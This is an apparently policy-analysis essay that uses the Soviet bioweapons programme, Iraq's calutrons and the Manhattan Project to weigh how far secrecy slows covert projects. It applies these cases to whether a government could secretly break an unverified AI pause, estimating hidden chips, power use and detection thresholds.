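The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons laboratories and factories for about 20 years, in breach of a treaty it had helped to negotiate. Germany, by contrast, had hidden its submarine designers but built most of its submarines in the open. The Soviet programme is the strongest evidence for the fear of secret cheating. The United States had already ended its own programme and nobody had a right to inspect, yet the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

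Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or poisons made by living things to spread disease. President Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969, keeping only defensive research, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but allows work on vaccines and other defences. A British draft had also covered research and included some verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

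### How the programme grew

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s it had achieved so little that commanders considered ending the work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits two men with reviving it. The account relies heavily on interviews with former weapons scientists because the military archives are still closed.

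One of the two was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet science was far behind in the field because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's biological programme and had to answer colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both could argue that the Americans would use the new methods to make deadlier germs. The leadership approved a much larger programme between 1969 and 1971, before it signed the treaty.

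A secret 1971 order called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical concern but answered to the General Staff. The disguise worked because the country already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs and food supplements, so a few more fermentation tanks did not look odd. Biopreparat's institutes did some civilian work and told the public that they did nothing else. They falsely told employees who could see that this was untrue that the other work was defensive research. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 staff, only about 30 had clearance for offensive work.

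The best-known figures for the programme's size come from Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), once Biopreparat's deputy director. *Bioweapons from Russia*, Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Alibek's total of about 70,000 scientists and technicians. Biopreparat had 40,000 of them, the Ministry of Defence 15,000, and the Ministry of Agriculture, which worked on diseases of crops and livestock, about 10,000. They worked at five military institutes and 47 other sites. Other estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 25,000 to 32,000, which would reduce the total to roughly 55,000 to 62,000. Many of these people ran production plants kept ready for war, so the number who designed weapons was much smaller.

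### What the West knew, and when

In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call Western intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The intelligence improved somewhat after April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died.

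*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American agencies pieced together what had happened at Sverdlovsk. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours in October 1979. That month the CIA had heard of 40 to 60 deaths but thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons store. Analysts then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. By March 1980 an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* contains the committee's text and the department's dissent. The department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence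 of current production.

Moscow blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city. The meat explanation was plausible enough to divide American experts. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He doubted the agency's explanation, and as late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet one. The Reagan administration had damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using "yellow rain", a fungal poison, in South-East Asia. Later investigations did not support that charge.

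Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. The team's paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. This did not settle what the plant was for. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of anthrax had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive work. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds.

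The first solid evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in late October 1989 (Zilinskas gives March) and described a huge network that was engineering new germs. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, by the journalist David Hoffman (2010), uses internal Kremlin papers to follow the response. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested privately. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account that misled even him. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still working from notes that read "We have no biological weapons". British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious, but without an admission.

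Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the breach to President Bush in February 1992. Alibek defected later that year and told the Americans how large the programme had been.

| Event | Date | Years after signing | Years after the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rumours from Sverdlovsk reach the West | October 1979 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| US agencies see a "high probability" of an active programme | March 1980 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
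| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Yeltsin admits the breach | February 1992 | 19.8 | 16.9 |

Large-scale cheating therefore went unproved for at least 14 years after the treaty took effect, and the well-founded suspicion that came earlier arose only because someone forgot to replace a filter. This weakens the case for expecting a big secret project to leak. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but nobody with Pasechnik's knowledge reached the West until 1989. However, the Soviet Union restricted foreign travel much more tightly than China does today.

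Inspections might have helped, judging by how the Politburo responded when it expected them. In 1986, while negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that would allow foreigners into Soviet plants, the Politburo set a timetable for destroying the biological weapons stocks and the machines that filled the bombs. The military repeatedly obtained delays but had destroyed both by about 1991. Research on new strains continued, since laboratories that also did civilian work were much easier to explain to a visitor than weapons stocks.

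### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet generals had strategic reasons to want the weapons. They thought the United States was ahead in missiles, and their troops had fought Chinese soldiers on the border in 1969. A disease that no enemy knew about or had a vaccine against might make up for some of these weaknesses. They also expected to keep the weapons secret. Brezhnev reportedly told a Politburo meeting in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and build up their forces in the meantime. Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to behave in much the same way.

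Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ warfare and used it to gain influence and money for biology. A payoff table that treats the Soviet Union as one player omits such motives. A government may start a secret project partly because an ambitious scientist has found an argument that wins funding, even if the country gains little from the project.

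There was also the belief that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at the secret laboratories that the Soviet Union had to develop biological weapons because the United States was still doing so. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories, which were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could still claim that the Americans had moved the work to universities and drug companies. Smirnov probably made this argument to doubtful generals, and it would have been hard to disprove.

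From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological programme, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Other parts of the government did not know about the operation, which ended in 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake". They believe that Soviet officials at least increased production of an anthrax weapon in the mistaken belief that the Americans were doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

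The deception probably did not cause the whole expansion. The available Politburo papers do not mention it, and none of the former insiders whom historians interviewed had heard of it. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had closed, but the generals and scientists below them had no way to check, and Zilinskas thinks that many may have believed what they heard. The lack of inspections therefore also harmed the United States, which had complied but could not prove it. If fear was a large part of the Soviet motive, regular Soviet visits to American laboratories might have weakened the case for cheating, though they would not have swayed the generals who simply wanted an advantage.

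### What the United States lost

The case is much weaker evidence that the honest party loses by complying. The United States gave up its biological weapons for its own reasons, more than two years before anyone signed the treaty. Summaries of official papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in the spring of 1969. Several departments contributed to a report, which the National Security Council considered that November.

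The weapons had little military appeal. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and a change in the wind can carry them the wrong way. The weapons were also cheap enough that poorer countries might learn from an American programme how to threaten the United States. Above all, Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that if anybody used germs on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, points out that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that they didn't see it as much of a sacrifice.

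Without the convention, then, the United States would probably still have had no biological weapons, and the Soviet Union would still have had a great many. The United States could also have left the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. From 1980 most American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union was probably cheating, but neither President Carter nor President Reagan withdrew, and Reagan spent more on biological defences instead. In terms of Gan's game, waiting was worth about as much to the United States as racing.

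The United States still lost something by giving up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept developing them. Soviet scientists were making plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics and trying to disguise germs so that doctors would be slow to identify them. Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet Union might have used contagious diseases on the survivors of an all-out nuclear war, or sickened the defenders of ports and airfields in a more limited one. NATO was badly prepared for either. American biological weapons would not have helped treat the sick, and the treaty allowed research on vaccines and detectors, but an active weapons programme might have given American scientists a better idea of what to defend against. Nixon's threat of nuclear retaliation also depended on the victims knowing that they had been attacked, and by whom.

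The Soviet Union seems to have got less from its cheating than the size of the programme suggests. It could not use the weapons to deter or threaten anyone while it denied having them. All the agents it stockpiled were natural or conventionally bred strains, and the genetically engineered ones were ready only around 1990, partly because secrecy slowed the laboratories. Alibek described plans to load anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody had completed or tested such a system. Estimates of the factories' wartime capacity differ enormously. Tucker gives 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague a week for the whole complex in 1987, while Wampler and Blanton give 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days for a single plant in Kazakhstan, which is more than nine tons a week.

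The American loss was also small partly by luck, because the two countries never fought. The danger has not entirely passed. Three Russian military institutes remain closed to outsiders, Russia now denies that the offensive programme existed, and Zilinskas fears that Russia could start another. The convention still has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced laboratory visits.

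### How a secret lead in AI might differ

Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. The United States has no such substitute for the most capable AI. Its nuclear weapons would still deter an open attack, but they would be a poor defence against a rival that used secretly developed AI to break into computer networks or invent better weapons. An AI pause would also require American companies to stop work that they and their government value highly, so how little the United States gave up in 1969 is a poor guide to how much it would give up in a pause.

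A secret AI system would also be useful in peacetime, whereas a store of anthrax is almost useless until a war starts. A government could put the system to work the day it was finished, and might use it for AI research, which could increase its lead. But using the system widely would risk revealing it, and keeping it in the laboratory would limit what it achieved.

Breaches of an AI pause would also have to be detected sooner. American agencies had good grounds to suspect a Soviet breach five years after the biological weapons treaty took effect. That was soon enough, because nothing the Soviet Union did in those years threatened to end its rivalry with the United States. If an AI pause lasted only two or three years, the same delay would mean that a breach was discovered after the pause had ended.

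Breaking an AI agreement would also leave different physical evidence. Anthrax grows in the same tanks as harmless bacteria, and a vial the size of a thumbnail can hold enough spores to start a new production line. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment, but the chips can also run models that the agreement permits, just as Biopreparat's tanks could make medicines. A government copying the Soviet method would probably hide its project inside a cloud computing company with many real customers.

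## How secrecy slows research and weapons programmes

A government that hides a weapons project inside an ordinary industry has to do the research and keep up the disguise at the same time, so the project loses speed, scale or quality. This happens even if the agreement provides for no inspectors, because the government still has to worry about spies, satellites and its own employees. An agreement that nobody can check might therefore still slow down a country that breaks it.

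Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes the fullest case that secrecy seriously hinders weapons programmes. She spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the former Soviet programme, and between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed people who had worked on Soviet and American biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can have the right information and expertise and still fail, because so much depends on how it organises its people. She thinks hiding a programme makes it much harder to organise well. Her book of the same name followed in 2014.

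### How hiding gets in the way

Secret programmes divide their staff into compartments, so that one defector can reveal only a little. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) describes how this worked in the Soviet Union, drawing on interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists and visits to 16 of their facilities. At the first of four levels, new recruits studied a virus or a bacterium without knowing why, and had orders not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. At the second level, they heard that their work would defend the country against American germs. They learned that it was for attack only at the third level, and heard about particular weapons only at the fourth. Few people knew everything that went on, even in their own institute. A scientist who doesn't know what a result is for can't warn anyone that it won't work, and a team may spend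 months on a problem that people down the corridor have already solved.

Compartmentalisation does most harm where knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and impossible to write down fully. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare the cell extract in which its scientists grew poliovirus. He succeeded there but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. People usually learn such skills by working side by side for months, and security officers discourage that kind of contact.

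Spreading a programme over many sites has a similar effect. The Soviet leadership avoided direct links between facilities so that nobody would learn too much, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this repeatedly caused trouble when one site tried to mass-produce what another had made in a test tube. The anthrax that escaped from Sverdlovsk in 1979 was still under development, and engineers completed the production process only in the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

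Disguised purchases cause other problems. Iraq bought equipment for its biological weapons through its trade ministry, with a cover story for each order. According to Smithson, it said that machines for filling weapons were for biological pesticides, and that 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, were for health ministry facilities. A buyer who lies about the purpose of a machine can't ask the maker how to adapt it. A secret programme also can't always choose its supplier, and may have to buy from whoever asks the fewest questions. The New York laboratory, by contrast, found that even calf serum varied with the supplier and the season, so it always bought from the same supplier.

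Cover work also takes up staff time. But Biopreparat's civilian products brought in money, some of it from exports, so the net cost may have been small. Nobody seems to have counted the hours.

Secrecy can also shrink the pool of recruits, though how much depends on what a government tells them. The Soviet programme attracted some of the country's best graduates by hiding the purpose of the jobs. Many objected when they found out, and one scientist threw up within minutes, but they did not feel able to leave. Iraq at first attracted top graduates by offering study abroad. By the mid-1980s it valued loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party over grades or technical skill, presumably because a disloyal expert could expose the programme.

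Finally, a hidden project has no outside critics. In open science, a rival laboratory will eventually try to repeat an important experiment. The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015) reports that Soviet scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about colleagues who faked results to avoid punishment, and about orders they carried out despite knowing they were impossible. Iraqi scientists also had good reason to exaggerate. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* records that Iraq imprisoned four senior managers of its biological programme in 1984 for making too little progress.

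Too little supervision can be just as bad. The South African government left Wouter Basson, the director of its biological programme, free of political and military control, and he used this freedom for personal gain, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). The political scientist Jacques Hymans, who reviews her book in the same roundtable, points out that the programme did succeed in its main task, making poisons for assassins.

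### Was it secrecy or bad management?

Her book puts the cost of the Soviet programme at $35 billion over about 60 years, against $700 million over 27 years for the American one. In her view, the Soviet programme still failed to turn genetically engineered germs into weapons, its main aim for the last two decades.

Smithson rates the Soviet programme more highly than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does. She reports that Soviet scientists turned antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax into weapons, and that the more exotic germs never reached production because money ran out in 1991. Western scientists who visited the laboratories marvelled at what the Soviet scientists had achieved with poor equipment. Much of this account depends on Ken Alibek, whose production figures the CIA and the Pentagon thought exaggerated. But if Smithson is even partly right, the Soviet failure was smaller than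 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says, and some of it had nothing to do with secrecy.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start. The Biological Weapons Convention did not exist yet, which also makes it hard to blame the slow progress on the need to hide from a treaty. Stalin's purges, Lysenko's campaign against genetics and ordinary military secrecy had already done a great deal of damage.

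Openness did not guarantee speed either. American weapons scientists could talk to colleagues in universities and allied countries, yet they told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to understand their germs well enough to use them as weapons. Vector, the secret Soviet virus institute, learned the necessary skills in about five years because experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained its staff. The comparison is loose because it relies on people's recollections of when they felt competent, but it suggests that good teachers may matter more than freedom to publish.

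The most useful evidence comes from comparisons within each country. Nolan (2016) highlights two in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of the book. When the Soviet government wanted a particular breakthrough or more production, it sometimes let scientists talk more freely, and their success rate rose. In its early years, the American programme classified too much and ran into problems like those of the Soviet programme, although it had no KGB officers in its laboratories and no Lysenko. Secrecy therefore seems to do harm by itself. The Soviet comparison probably overstates this harm, because the government relaxed its rules for the projects it cared about most, which may also have had the best people and equipment.

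Hymans asks how such a badly organised programme achieved anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because Soviet scientists could avoid Moscow's attention, whereas the few hundred Iraqis in Saddam Hussein's programme could not avoid his. If so, some of the compartments that slowed the work also protected it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a few capable directors and politicians found ways round the obstacles. According to the Arms Control Association's review, one director kept political pressure away from his staff and let them solve problems together, and even talk to foreign scientists.

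She also rejects the search for a single cause, arguing that secrecy, political interference, poor organisation and a bad economy made one another worse. This is plausible, since a government that is afraid of leaks will put informers in its laboratories, and the informers will frighten people into faking results. But it means that an adviser can't use her cases to estimate how much faster the same Soviet scientists would have worked if they had not had to hide.

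### Iraq's hidden uranium

Iraq's nuclear programme is a closer comparison, because it copied a method that the United States had used in the Second World War. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, raising the share of the rare isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to the 90% or so that suits a bomb. Its main method used calutrons, which bend a beam of charged uranium atoms with large electromagnets. The lighter uranium-235 atoms bend more sharply and land in a separate collector. Calutrons are slow and use a great deal of electricity, and the United States had largely abandoned them for this purpose after the war. But they suited Iraq because the basic design was public, local factories could make many of the parts, and nobody was looking for them.

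| | Iraq | Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1982 to January 1991 | Late 1941 (first experiments) to July 1945 |
| Calutrons running at the main plant | 8 | 1,152 |
| Output | About 1.3 kg of uranium, enriched to an average of 3–7% | About 64 kg, enriched to an average of about 80% |
| Cost | Up to $10 billion for the whole nuclear programme | About $480 million, or $3.5 billion in 1990 prices |

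The Iraqi output figure is what the government later declared to inspectors, and it includes uranium from its research site. The $10 billion is a rough outside estimate that also covers work on other enrichment methods and on the bomb itself. Other plants boosted the American machines' output in the last months of the war by supplying them with uranium that was already partly enriched.

Iraq had planned about 90 calutrons at its main plant, Tarmiya, which would have made about 15 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year. After nine years it had less than a tenth of the machines, and its uranium was far below bomb grade. Secrecy certainly caused some of the delay. Iraq chose an inefficient method partly because it was easy to hide, and could not openly hire foreign experts to make it work.

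But Iraq also spent most of the 1980s at war with Iran, and it had far fewer engineers than the United States. Saddam Hussein's scientists were also afraid of him. Lynn Eden's introduction to the reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book cites research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, which found that they gave him unrealistic timetables. Nobody knows how long an Iraqi calutron plant would have taken without the need to hide it, so the gap between the two columns is an upper limit on the delay caused by secrecy, and the actual delay was probably much shorter.

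Foreign help could make up for some of this. In 1987, a second Iraqi team began work on centrifuges, a more efficient way to enrich uranium. With secret help from German engineers, it was testing a machine about three years later. The engineers also became potential witnesses, but Iraq kept its calutrons secret from Western governments until after the 1991 Gulf War.

### What economists have measured

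Two studies measure the harm that secrecy does to research, though neither covers a covert weapons project. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 of those submitted for a patent. The orders covered subjects such as radar, codes and synthetic materials. Anyone who disobeyed risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

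Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, uses that date as a natural experiment. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, mainly because of when the inventor applied. If secrecy holds back later research, the inventions that stayed secret longest should have led to fewer later inventions. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) quotes a figure from an earlier version of Gross's paper: later patents cited the 1945 secret patents 15% more often than the 1940 ones.

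Gross attributes the lost citations to follow-on inventions that were not made. Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their research into other fields, and in 1960 they were still avoiding the fields the orders had affected. The shift was greatest among companies that did no research for the war effort, and large companies were less affected.

The 13% decline is a poor estimate of how much secrecy would slow a covert project. The orders took away patent rights as well as restricting information, so part of the decline may have come from companies that no longer expected to make money, which isn't a concern for a state laboratory. Citations also measure how outsiders used an invention once they could read about it, and a cheating government may be glad that outsiders can't build on its work. The figure is more relevant to compartments within a project, because two teams that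 are barred from talking to each other are in much the same position as strangers.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the opposite problem, in which scientists can no longer learn from others. The First World War split researchers into hostile camps. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war the Allies kept German scientists out of many international conferences. The economists compared scientists whose fields had depended on leading foreign research with those who had relied more on research from their own countries.

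After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%, so losing access to the best work was especially harmful. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of any other wartime disruption that affected both equally.

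Researchers in a secret laboratory are less isolated than a German chemist was in 1916, because they can read everything that others publish. But they can't ask the authors questions or show them a draft. These results therefore probably overstate how much secrecy would slow a covert project while everyone else continues to work openly. They may be a better guide to an AI pause, because much of the leading research that a cheater would want to read would no longer be published.

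### Why the Manhattan Project was fast

The obvious objection is that secrecy did not cripple the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project went from a small research effort to a working weapon in about three years, even though most of the roughly 130,000 people it employed at its peak did not know what they were making.

Money made up for much of the delay that compartmentalisation caused in the Manhattan Project. The project spent about $2 billion, and when its managers did not know which way of making bomb material would work, they built plants for several at once. A poorer programme would have had to choose, and a wrong choice could have delayed it by years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the project still had to compete with other war work for funds and materials, and she credits its military director, General Leslie Groves, with keeping politicians informed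 and supportive.

The war also made people willing to cooperate. Leading physicists moved to the desert without being told much, newspapers agreed not to write about atomic research, and politicians accepted that they could not ask questions. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began to look into one of the plants in 1943, the secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Such deference could have protected a corrupt manager as easily as a competent one, so the United States was fortunate to have chosen its managers well.

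Scientists inside Los Alamos could talk to each other about their work. Groves wanted each person to know only what the job required, but Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, insisted on a regular meeting where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Alexander Montgomery, another of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reviewers, thinks Oppenheimer's main talent was as a manager who brought separate parts of the project together.

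In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. Feynman then got permission to tell them they were working on a bomb. They became excited, found better methods and worked at night, and solved nine problems in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. The story is an anecdote, and the soldiers would have improved with practice anyway, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of the same people before and after they learned what their work was for.

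Feynman also recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in a way that could have set off a nuclear reaction, because the army had not told them enough to recognise the danger. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on the bomb, complained that restricting what each group knew had delayed the project by many months. Secrecy therefore did some harm, but the harm looks small because the project succeeded and nobody can rerun it without secrecy to find out how much sooner it might have finished.

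The Manhattan Project also had an easier task than a treaty violator would have. No agreement banned it, so it had to hide its work but not its existence. It could build whole towns and one of the largest buildings in the world, and take materials that other factories needed. The Soviet Union still found out about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later supplied details of the design. The free discussion that made Los Alamos productive also let a single spy there learn a great deal.

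### Why no single discount fits

Economists have measured only one of the costs in this section, the effect on patents and papers when information stops moving. The evidence on cover work, disguised purchases, weaker recruits and the absence of critics comes from interviews and stories. Many are convincing, but none shows how many months a project lost. Most of the programmes that historians can study in detail also belonged to dictatorships, and came to light because someone defected or the government lost a war or lost power. A well-run covert programme that achieved its aim and then closed might have left little evidence.

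Not all the delays caused by secrecy grow with the length of a project, so assuming a rough average, such as two-thirds of normal speed, can mislead. Faked results and compartments slow the research for as long as it lasts, whereas preparing a hidden site and buying equipment under false names may cause only a single delay at the start. Suppose the work would take one year in the open. It would take 18 months either at two-thirds of normal speed or with a six-month delay at the start. If the work would take three years in the open, it would take 54 months at the slower pace but only 42 with the initial delay.

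## Estimating how far a secret AI project could get

A secret AI project needs chips, electricity, people who can build frontier models, and ideas for improving those models. Researchers have estimated how much of each could stay hidden, but most assume a treaty with inspectors and audited chip factories. The claim that an unverifiable deal is worthless, however, is about a rival that outsiders can watch only through satellites, sales records and spies.

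If every known data centre has inspectors, a cheating government can use only the chips they have failed to find. Without inspectors, it can also train a forbidden model in a known data centre. A pause that lets people keep using existing models keeps those data centres running, and satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Chips

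The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and has drafted a treaty for it. In answer to critics who expect China to cheat, a MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the treaty's monitoring. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The range is wide because, the researcher says, nobody knows the true number. The guess assumes audits of suppliers, spot checks in chip factories and monitoring of data centres. Under these measures the hidden stock would shrink, because chips wear out and a secret project could not easily replace them.

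MIRI thinks that if leaders came to believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, their governments would accept these intrusions and back the treaty with sanctions and, in the end, force. This is a reasonable answer to people who expect China to evade a well-policed treaty, but it does not help an adviser whose government has been offered a deal without the policing.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

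The limit makes sense only if somebody is monitoring the chips whose owners are known. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and the same analysts, who searched only for large facilities, had located ones holding just 15% of the world's total. A Chinese company that bought its chips openly could also lend them to a state project. In an unverified deal, the better upper limit is therefore the number of chips in China, which is about 1.1 million according to the data Koopmanschap and Barten use. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to that total, but the foreign owners might notice how they were being used.

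The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the most ambitious scheme for finding chips. Its planners expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that the scenario itself has a slightly different figure. After a year of declarations and mutual inspections, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Investigators fail to trace about 1% of sales, then find half of those chips in data centres spotted by satellite.

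These estimates depend on access. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scheme is not really "trustless", since each government would have to trust the other's opening declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Friedman adds that the planners concede that many of the systems they need do not exist yet. An adviser who applies the 1% figure to a deal without declarations or inspectors is assuming the access that critics say is missing.

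### Electricity and buildings

A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the chips can draw almost 130 megawatts, not counting cooling. For comparison, the developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to bring it to about 1.2 gigawatts in 2026.

The last column below shows how long each stock of chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs larger than that. The times assume that each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that all the chips work together well.

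| H100-equivalents | Power | Share of a 1.2-gigawatt campus | Time for a run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 1% | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 11% | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 640 megawatts | 53% | 2 months |
| 1.1 million | 1,400 megawatts | 117% | 4 weeks |

Hidden chips would not always amount to a hidden frontier programme, though people who worry about cheating often assume they would. At the bottom of MIRI's range, a single frontier-scale run would take longer than most proposed pauses would last. At the top of the range, the worry is justified. What counts as cheating also depends on the terms of the deal. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 10,000 chips could pass in three days. That would be a clear breach, but the resulting model would be well behind those already on sale.

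Satellites are the main tool that works without the other side's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because few other buildings of that size have such large cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The threshold comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the data centres in that analysis weren't being hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

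Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the problem to get worse. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 of them, and they worry about better techniques for training one model across many sites. They cite an estimate that the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a building with the same electricity supply could hold about four times as much computing power after three years, if the cheating government could get the newer chips.

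An adviser can use these thresholds to estimate how likely outsiders are to notice a new building. They are almost no use for estimating whether outsiders would notice a known data centre switching to forbidden work, which is the easier way to cheat in an unverified deal.

### People

MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suspects that only a few hundred are critical to progress. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the best 500 stopped work, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. MIRI sees the small number as an advantage because inspectors could keep track of 500 people. In a deal without inspectors, it would help a cheating government, because a small project is easier to hide. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had tens of thousands of staff, went unproved for years.

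Outsiders would have some clues. In normal times, a well-known researcher who left a company and stopped publishing would attract attention. Georgy Flerov suspected a secret American bomb project in 1942 because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. During a pause, though, most frontier researchers would have stopped publishing, so one researcher's silence would be weak evidence of a secret project.

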